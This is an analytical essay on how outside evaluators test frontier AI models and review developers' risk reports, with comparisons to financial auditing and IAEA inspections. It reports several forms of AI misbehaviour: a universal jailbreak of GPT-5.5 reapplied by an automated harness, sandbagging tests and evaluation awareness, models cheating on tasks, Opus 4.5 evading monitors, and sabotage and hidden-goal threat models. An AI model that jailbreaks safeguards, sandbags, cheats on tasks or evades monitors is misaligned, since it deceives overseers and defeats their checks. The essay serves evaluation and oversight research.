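OpenAI's May 2026 playbook deals mainly with how to get a valid score and what to infer from it. It divides claims into three kinds, each needing a different harness (the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes).

An evaluator making a claim about what a model *can* do should test it with the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use. On OpenAI's hacking tests, for example, GPT-5.5 did better with a harness that used compaction, a way of preserving relevant context as a task gets longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

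OpenAI recommends reporting a score as only a lower bound if performance is still improving at the largest token budget tested. Its example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59% by raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A gain of that size would take a model from 10 completed steps of an attack to about 16. AISI expects further improvement beyond 100 million tokens. Elsewhere, it reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, but warns that its samples are too small for precise rates.

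A larger token budget does not always raise scores. The Decoder reports that in AISI's study, all the models reached a plateau within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. An evaluator should therefore try several budgets before treating a score as a lower bound or a ceiling. The same study found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week, so a fixed budget can make the longest tasks impossible.

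To claim that one model is better than another, an evaluator should test both with the same tasks, scoring and budget, even if this holds some models back. In one of its hacking test suites, AISI limits all models to 2.5 million tokens and a simple agent. Without the limit, recent models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. AISI acknowledges that the limited results understate what models can do, so the figures are useful for comparing models but should not be quoted as the most a model can do.

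To claim that safeguards hold, an evaluator must test them with an attack as strong as the expected adversary could mount. In its tests of GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that bypasses the safeguards for many different requests. Its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept applying the pattern over long exchanges, even after the safeguards had blocked an attempt. If they had tried only simple prompts and failed, they could have claimed only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, so the result applies to that list.

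OpenAI is itself a developer, and evaluators should read the playbook with that in mind. Its demand for strong elicitation is not simply self-serving, because strong elicitation tends to raise the measured level of dangerous abilities. Other advice is more convenient for the company. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through its own product, Codex, and gives them guidance on getting the best performance. The company may well know best, but an evaluator that relies on this guidance has to assume that it omits nothing important. OpenAI also warns, correctly, that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate a problem, but a developer could use the same argument to dismiss almost any successful attack. Agreeing on the attacker's budget before the test makes such a dismissal harder.

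### What a clean result rules out

Evaluators often report that they looked for a behaviour and did not find it. The calculation for the sample of Hugging Face messages also applies here, with clean runs in place of traced messages. If *n* independent runs are all clean, the highest rate of misbehaviour *p* that is compatible with this at 95% confidence comes from the equation

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

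After 300 clean runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, which is 3 divided by the number of runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs.

A rate of 1% may be far too high for a widely used model. GPT-5.6 Sol did something seriously objectionable in about 1 in 400 of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks. At that rate, an evaluator with 300 runs would have a 47% chance of seeing no cases, and would need about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about 25 cases a day.

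The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If an evaluator repeats 10 tasks 30 times each, and the behaviour depends entirely on the task, it has 10 independent observations rather than 300. The limit is then about 26%, not 1%. Similarly, METR's note says that to measure the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. With less variety, it could miss the kind of task that makes the model fail.

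An evaluator must also recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If its monitoring catches only half the cases, 300 runs with no detected cases are consistent with a true rate as high as about 2%.

More runs alone can't establish the limits of what a model can do. An evaluator that repeats a failed attack 300 times with a weak harness gets a precise measure of the model's performance with that harness, but doesn't learn whether the model could succeed with a better one. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. AISI does not take this as proof that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the simulation. A test that started the model inside the industrial network would give better evidence.

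Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of each success. At $20 an attempt, this attack would cost about $2,000 per success, which many criminals could afford.

### When the model recognises the test

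The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves under conditions like those of the test. If the model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the rate in real use could be much higher, and more runs of the same kind would not reveal the difference. The playbook calls this problem evaluation awareness, where a model recognises, or seems to recognise, that it is being evaluated and may adjust its behaviour.

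Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or make it unlearn the abilities in question, which gave it an incentive to answer wrongly. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on both versions of one test and 99.6% on another. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognized a possible alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in the counterfactual versions. The 52% figure comes from OpenAI's summary, so it remains developer-supplied until a reader has checked it against Apollo's own report.

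GPT-5.5 may not be inclined to sandbag, or it may have recognised the test and done what it thought the testers wanted. The samples without signs of suspicion slightly favour the first explanation, because the model's scores were almost perfect overall and so must have been almost perfect in those samples too. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and Apollo could examine only what the model wrote.

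Evaluation awareness also weakens a clean result. Suppose a model shows signs of suspecting a test in 52% of 300 clean runs, and the evaluator counts only the other 144. The upper limit on the misbehavior rate rises from 1% to about 2%. Even that limit applies to real use only if the model had no suspicions it left unwritten and the remaining runs resemble real use. They may not, because situations that give a model a strong motive to misbehave can also look staged. The evaluator would then be keeping the runs in which the model had the least reason to misbehave.

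Replaying real conversations can make a test look less like a test, but it shows only how a model responds to situations that have already arisen. The playbook offers no general solution, and OpenAI says that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment.

### What more access changes

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that outside evaluators need more than the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. An evaluator with access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can search for successful attacks more systematically, study what happens inside the model, and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 in 2023. Access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results helps an evaluator find problems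 it would not have thought to test for.

One objection to giving evaluators deep access is security, since every outsider who has it is another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* disclose that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026. The key was only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

Developers have since granted some of this access. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo read its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. Apollo needed this access for its finding about GPT-5.5, because the model's answers alone would have looked entirely reassuring. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also received what it calls a "railfree" version. METR's list of what OpenAI provided does not include the model's weights or the ability to fine-tune the model.

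Some outsiders have also tested the protections that developers use internally. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. They could not have done this with the access customers get.

METR's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, shows how much a short evaluation before release leaves unresolved. METR had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, including a version of an AI research contest and a set of conceptual reasoning problems (METR, 2026). It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved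 the final text.

Tests of the model can help show whether it would accelerate research. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate improvements over the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 and no sudden jump. In long tasks, METR also saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided, and it thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research. But these tests cannot show whether AI had already accelerated Anthropic's research, because that is a question about the company.

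Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company's internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. It adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination", which also includes the conclusion that the model cannot replace research staff. But METR had written that it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. "Consistent with" is a weak phrase, because even a test that could not have contradicted the company's conclusion would be consistent with it.

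METR had much better evidence for a report that it published on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty.

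On the simplest reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, because it accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2. This is just below the doubling that Anthropic had said it did not see, so both statements could be true, though they leave very different impressions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

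Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster. Another evaluator could repeat many of METR's tests of Opus 5.5 by paying for access to the released model, but could repeat the November analysis only if Anthropic let it see the same data.

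## Reviewing a developer's written risk case

METR had about eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its November report. A reviewer often has only a written report, for which the developer has already gathered the evidence, drawn the conclusion and chosen the wording.

Someone reviewing a written risk case can judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the evidence would be strong enough if it were accurate, and what is missing. In 2025, for example, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. It treated this as one sign that the model could not carry out very complex plans. METR objected that such a weakness is barely evidence about a model's ability. METR didn't need to test the model to make this objection, because the fault was in how Anthropic reasoned from the evidence to its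 conclusion. But readers therefore learned nothing new about Opus 4 from the objection, and Anthropic's argument would have seemed just as sound if it had reported a false test score.

Readers can easily confuse four verdicts that a reviewer might reach:

- *The conclusion is true.* This is a claim about the world, so the reviewer has to know that the facts are right as well as the reasoning.
- *The report supports the conclusion.* If the facts are as the developer states them, a reader should accept the conclusion.
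- *The reviewer agrees on other grounds.* The reviewer believes the conclusion at least partly because of evidence that the report doesn't contain.
- *The report does not support the conclusion.* The conclusion may still be true, but the report gives too little reason to believe it.

In May 2026, in its third published review of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said that the report had not shown it to be true. A teacher could respond in much the same way to a pupil who writes that 17 is prime because it is odd. The pupil's argument fails, since it would also make 15 prime, but the teacher can confirm that 17 is prime by trying the possible divisors.

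### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) explains that its safety policy did not yet require the first report, which covered Opus 4, but that the company expected to need one for more capable models. The first report was therefore practice, and the company had less to lose from an unfavourable review than it would have before an important release.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic then examined nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

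METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic shared a draft. Anthropic also supplied a critique by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. It allowed METR to ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of misbehaving agents but decided, after consulting Anthropic's researchers, that the agents' behaviours were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect.

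METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, as it had done with OpenAI for GPT-5. This time it published the questions but could not publish the answers. For example, readers can see that METR asked whether training had penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception, but not how Anthropic answered.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers. One interview is a weak check. If 1 in 10 well-informed employees would notice a particular error, one interview would miss it 90% of the time, and ten independent interviews would miss it about 35% of the time. The method is still good, because employees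 who haven't read the official answers can't repeat them.

The most important correction came from following up on Anthropic's answers. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR had no other source that contradicted this, but when it asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. This matters because Anthropic relied on that reasoning to detect hidden motives.

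Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was similar enough to earlier models for experience with them to be informative. It supported this with an estimate of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. METR received the estimate and some of the method but could not directly verify the figures. The public could not check them either, because the estimate was among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment.

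On the main question, METR found the evidence for the critical parts of the argument rigorous enough in total to support the report's conclusion. METR also agreed that the risk itself was very low, but this agreement is best read as conditional on the many facts it took from Anthropic. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had had to assume good faith on many claims and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

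METR's main disagreement was about motives that a model never writes down. A model might learn to avoid mentioning a bad goal much as people follow habits, without having to plan how to hide it. Anthropic's evidence showed that Opus 4 was bad at concealing complex reasoning, but the model might still be able to conceal a simple motive. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence.

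An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 and 9. Some of the final issues were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the exercise led them to revise their threat models substantially and supported changes in training that make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They did not endorse every criticism, and chose to publish with some disagreements unresolved.

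### The Opus 4.6 report, reviewed twice

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared on 11 February 2026. METR received the full text, including five passages that the public would not see, and a draft of the internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. After reading a draft of METR's review, Anthropic revised the report and sent a new version on 3 March, which METR assessed in a second 2026 document with the same title.

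| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
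| The model's limits and Anthropic's safeguards make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Agree | Agree |
| Overall, the risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR agreed that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, but this finding provides little reassurance unless the model could not have hidden such goals, as the next row claims. Suppose that 5% of models trained this way had dangerous goals and that the assessment never raised a false alarm. If it detected 90% of dangerous models, a clean result would lower the chance that a model was dangerous from 5% to about 0.5%. If it detected only 20%, the chance would fall only to about 4%. METR did not know which case was closer to the truth because it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals.

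METR doubted the assessment for two reasons. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which a model might recognise as tests. Outsiders, including METR, had also seen bad behaviour in Opus 4.6 that the assessment had not caught. While measuring time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It warns that it used different infrastructure and different procedures for detecting cheating, which may partly explain the difference. Cheating on a task is very different from pursuing a hidden goal, but the cheating gave METR some reason to think that the assessment had missed other things.

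METR could still agree with the overall conclusion because Anthropic also argued that the model lacked the ability to do great harm under its safeguards. But METR found significant problems with this argument too. Anthropic had not measured how well the model could reason in hidden ways when trained hard to do so. In METR's preliminary tests, the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off. METR had not yet run these tests on Opus 4.6 but inferred that it could probably do the same.

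METR also relied on evidence from outside the report. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident or the discovery of a dramatic new ability. Its verdict therefore rests partly on the report and partly on this record of public use. A reviewer advising on whether to release the model would not have had that record.

#### Doubts that private answers removed

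METR used the label "issue resolved by private correspondence" for criticisms that it withdrew after Anthropic gave it information that was not in the report. One of these criticisms concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that nobody would notice. Anthropic had left out the results, saying it did not trust them because it had failed to draw out the model's full ability. METR asked how the model had done, and Anthropic replied that its performance was low. The label lets readers see that METR had a doubt and relied on the developer's word to resolve it, which they could not have known if METR had silently dropped the criticism.

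Private answers can also raise doubts. The SHADE-Arena test measures whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this kind of task than its predecessors. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at deception and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. When a developer admits an error, a reviewer has some reason to trust its candour, but also has evidence about how often its tests go wrong.

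METR assessed the five redactions by the criteria it had used for the pilot report. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the information from its private answers out of the report. Unlike a redaction, an omission of this kind is not visible to readers.

Comparing a report with its predecessor is an easy way to find such gaps. One of the 2025 report's conditions for applying its conclusion to later models was that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale. METR noticed that the new report omitted this condition and asked for it to be restored, because the model could have better opportunities for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. METR still had this objection when it reviewed the March version.

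#### Why METR published both reviews

After Anthropic's revisions, METR removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the origins of bad goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, although bad goals could also arise at other stages. Removing this issue helped METR move from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about training. The counts don't show how Anthropic addressed each criticism. A developer can add evidence, but it can also narrow a claim or delete the sentence the reviewer disliked, and neither of those edits changes the risk.

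METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the February version, because it covers the report as METR first received it. This is good advice for judging how well Anthropic reasons without help. The company wrote the corrected version after an expert had pointed out the mistakes, so that version may be a poor guide to its judgment on the many decisions that no outsider reviews. Readers checking Anthropic's final public text will find the March review easier to match with it.

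The terms gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to limit to redactions in future. METR could mention throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it was never published. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. In June 2026, METR disclosed that one of its staff members had later directly tested some of the monitoring described in the report.

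### Agreement with a conclusion the report did not support

In May 2026 METR reviewed a different argument about the same model. Anthropic claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) traces this argument to a survey of 16 employees. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer show that it lacked the relevant abilities. Anthropic instead asked the employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It concluded from their answers that the model could not automate AI research, and inferred from this that the risk in every field was low.

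METR received the survey questions, details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of the company's research. This material revealed several weaknesses that the published summary did not. For example, the lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had believed that the chance was 40%, which would be alarming in a report that concludes the risk is very low, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

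The survey's title and introduction also presented it as a way to rule the threshold in or out, and the table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage reassuring answers. Its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Three thought the model was likely to become a replacement within three months, and two thought it already could be one. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic rechecked only the worrying answers, the follow-up could only make the overall result less worrying. Some of the other eleven might have become more worried if questioned too. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had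 put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question and counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review. METR had made a related mistake in its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, where it criticised the follow-up but wrote, without attributing the claim, that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only when it asked for details of the survey. A reviewer can therefore repeat a developer's error even while criticising the developer's evidence.

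Some of METR's objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, but did not argue that it would happen before the automation of, say, biological weapons research. A model could also be dangerous without fully automating AI research. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still become much faster. METR was therefore "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. Its November report on Anthropic's research measured this kind of partial acceleration.

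METR gave two of the four verdicts at once. It found the report's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It explained that it would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone, but that it had since seen the results of its own tests and knew of no credible public reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in a key field.

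The outside evidence is also limited, because a developer might not have announced that a model had begun to automate AI research internally. But Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months, so many researchers elsewhere had a chance to try automating AI research with it, and METR had a separate reason, from its tests, to think they would fail.

A reader who looked only at METR's summary table could miss how badly the argument had failed. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. Because METR believed the conclusion for other reasons, none of the faults could count as critical, and the table shows "significant issues" beside "agree". METR acknowledges that without the outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough.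 The rating therefore depends on both the argument and the reviewer's other knowledge. Reviewers could avoid this by first rating how well the report alone supports its conclusion, and then stating separately whether they believe it.

METR again published two versions of its review. It removed one significant and one minor issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to clarify the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. These corrections made the account of the survey more accurate without strengthening the survey as evidence, and METR's verdict stayed the same.

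### Reviewing a case or building one

When METR announced the pilot review, it distinguished a review from an assessment in which an outsider builds its own case for or against a risk. In a review, the developer sets out the evidence and argument, and the outsider criticises them. An outsider that builds its own case also chooses the question and decides which evidence matters.

Anthropic's risk case for Opus 4.6 relied heavily on simulated scenarios. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026, METR made its own case about four companies' internal agents and gave little weight to staged demonstrations or to benchmarks of how models tend to behave. It relied more on real incidents, some public and others reported privately by the companies, and on agents' cheating in its own tests. It also set the agents eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. METR says the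 breadth of this work allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

An independent case can rest partly on information the evaluator didn't observe directly. METR wrote the argument, but some of its premises were attestations from the companies.

Critics of document review can point out that the developer decides what gets reviewed. Anthropic defined sabotage, listed the pathways and set the threshold for automated research. A reviewer who agrees with every step may still leave readers with a false impression if the list omits the most serious danger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) found it odd that the company's August 2026 report did not include cyberattacks among its main threats.

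Thresholds can also change between reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who is asked only whether a model meets the current threshold could correctly give opposite verdicts on the same model before and after such a change.

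The developer also usually decides whether a review takes place. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one. Outsiders can still criticise whatever a company publishes, but those who have only the public text can't ask to see the survey form. MCNAIR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to develop new tests with third parties and conduct independent risk assessments.

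A review can uncover facts that no test of a model would reveal. METR could have run Opus 4.6 on thousands of tasks without learning that Anthropic's judgment depended on 16 employees, or that one of them had not answered the question. Tests alone also would not have shown what Anthropic discovered about its own training when METR questioned it in 2025. Reviews also give developers a reason to write down their assumptions, which makes them much easier to challenge.

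A reviewer can object to the developer's framing, as METR did when it argued that partial automation could be dangerous. But omissions are hard to notice once the reviewer has read a long and careful argument. A reviewer could reduce this problem by writing its own list of dangers before opening the developer's report and publishing the list with the review. Readers could then see which dangers the developer had not considered, even if the reviewer had no time to investigate them.

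## Matching the form of the conclusion to the evidence

METR used the word "agree" both for a conclusion that Anthropic had supported well and for one that it had not, and explained the difference in the text. Evaluators often keep the same conclusion and add caveats as the evidence gets weaker. Someone else summarising the report can easily leave those caveats out. Auditors and nuclear inspectors instead choose from a small set of conclusions, and the evidence they could obtain determines which of them they may issue.

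### Reasonable and limited assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international auditing standards. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised), Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews* (2013) is the general standard for examining claims other than past financial results, such as a company's report on its environmental performance. The standard has two assurance levels, which are the degrees of confidence an examination can be designed to give.

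For *reasonable assurance*, the examiner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The conclusion then takes a positive form, such as "In our opinion, the company has stated its emissions correctly in all material respects."

For *limited assurance*, the examiner accepts a higher risk of reaching a wrong conclusion and does less work. It may check fewer items and rely more on questions to staff. The conclusion is worded negatively: "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the company has misstated its emissions."

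The value of the second sentence, like that of METR's "we didn't find cases", depends on how hard the examiner looked. Limited assurance can mean anything from slightly more than a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The standard therefore requires the report to summarise the work and to warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

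One report can combine the two levels. An examiner might give reasonable assurance on emissions from a company's own factories and limited assurance on its suppliers' emissions. An AI evaluator could similarly use the positive form for what it measured and the negative form for what it only discussed with the developer's staff.

An examiner can't make up for a vague question by offering a lower level of assurance. The standard calls the benchmarks for judging a claim "criteria", and criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. For example, an examiner who can't define "green" can't give even limited assurance that a company is green.

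An examiner also cannot pass responsibility for the conclusion to a specialist. A report may mention an outside expert's work, but its wording must not imply that the examiner is any less responsible for the result. An AI evaluator that hires a biologist to grade a model's answers would likewise remain responsible for its conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

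### When evidence is missing and when it is bad

Auditors of financial accounts have three alternatives to a clean opinion, which IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* sets out in a table much like this one:

| | The problem is material but contained | The problem is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
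| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the accounts, a substantial proportion of them, or something fundamental to understanding them. If an auditor can't count the stock in one of a company's fifty shops, a qualified opinion may be enough. If the company keeps everything in a single warehouse and won't let the auditor in, the auditor may be unable to give any opinion.

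Auditors issue an adverse opinion when they have enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when they lack the evidence to form an opinion. PCAOB's *AS 3105*, the American counterpart, forbids auditors to disclaim an opinion because they believe that the accounts are materially wrong. Without this rule, auditors could use a disclaimer to avoid telling shareholders that the accounts are wrong. By the same logic, an AI evaluator that has watched a model defeat its safeguards can't cite its lack of access to the training data as a reason to report that it was "unable to conclude whether the safeguards work."

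ISA 705 also requires auditors to ask managers to lift any restriction they impose after the audit has begun. If the managers refuse, the auditors must tell the company's board and look for another way to get the evidence. If they find none, they must qualify the opinion when the possible effects are contained. When the effects could be pervasive, they must withdraw from the audit if they can, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Before withdrawing, they must tell the board about any misstatements they have found that would have affected the opinion. The PCAOB similarly says that auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

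The PCAOB is just as strict about wording. A qualified opinion must contain "except" or "exception", because "subject to" is neither clear nor forceful enough. The exception must also concern the possible effects of the missing evidence, and not the restriction itself. Compare two sentences that an AI evaluator might write:

- "Except for our lack of access to the training data, we conclude that the model does not hide its reasoning."
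- "Except for any hidden reasoning that the training data might have revealed, we conclude that the model does not hide its reasoning."

The first sounds like a remark about paperwork. The second is almost absurd because the exception covers the whole claim. An evaluator who wrote it out would probably see that it should disclaim a conclusion.

If auditors can't carry out one procedure but another gives them enough evidence, the gap doesn't count as a scope limitation, and they may still give a clean opinion. METR did something similar when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol without a robust time horizon estimate. An auditor would ask whether the substitute evidence was good enough, since part of it came from OpenAI.

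The PCAOB also distinguishes evidence that doesn't exist yet from evidence that the auditor couldn't get. Nobody can know today how a lawsuit will end, so the lack of a verdict is not a scope limitation. There is a scope limitation if relevant documents exist, or once did, and the company discarded them or won't hand them over. Evidence of how customers will use a model next year doesn't exist yet, so its absence is not a scope limitation. HPIM, the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, existed but the investigators couldn't access it, so its absence was a scope limitation, whatever OpenAI's reasons for restricting access.

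An AI evaluator that can't reach an overall conclusion should still report its partial findings. Auditing rules are stricter. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not approve individual items in them, and the PCAOB tells the auditor not to list the procedures performed, because the list could overshadow the disclaimer. Applying these rules to AI evaluations would withhold too much from readers, since a count of successful attacks is useful even when the evaluator can't judge the overall risk. But partial findings could also overshadow a disclaimer in an AI evaluation, so the evaluator should say in the first sentence that it can't answer the main question and report the partial findings afterwards.

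### What nuclear inspectors may conclude about a state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors verify the declaration.

Iraq had such an agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, partly at Tuwaitha, where they had regularly checked declared material. Accounting for everything Iraq showed them would not have revealed the rest. The agency's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement whose model text dates from 1997. It gives inspectors more information and access to more places so that they can look for undeclared material.

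The IAEA now draws different conclusions for different states. In its report for 2025, it drew the strongest conclusion for 75 states, according to an EU (2026) statement to the IAEA's board in June. The full counts for the weaker groups are for 2024 and come from the IAEA and a table by JAEA (2026), Japan's atomic energy research agency.

| What the agency has | What it concludes | Number of states |
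|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, with its evaluation complete | *All* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 (2025) |
| The same agreements, with its evaluation still under way | *Declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 61 (2024); 63 under evaluation (2025) |
| Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | *Declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 31 (2024) |
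| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | None | 14 (2024) |

The two positive conclusions differ by one word. For a state in the third row, the agency lacks the access to judge whether undeclared material exists, and it doesn't suggest that the state is hiding any. The second row shows that the right of access isn't enough on its own, because inspectors also need time to use it.

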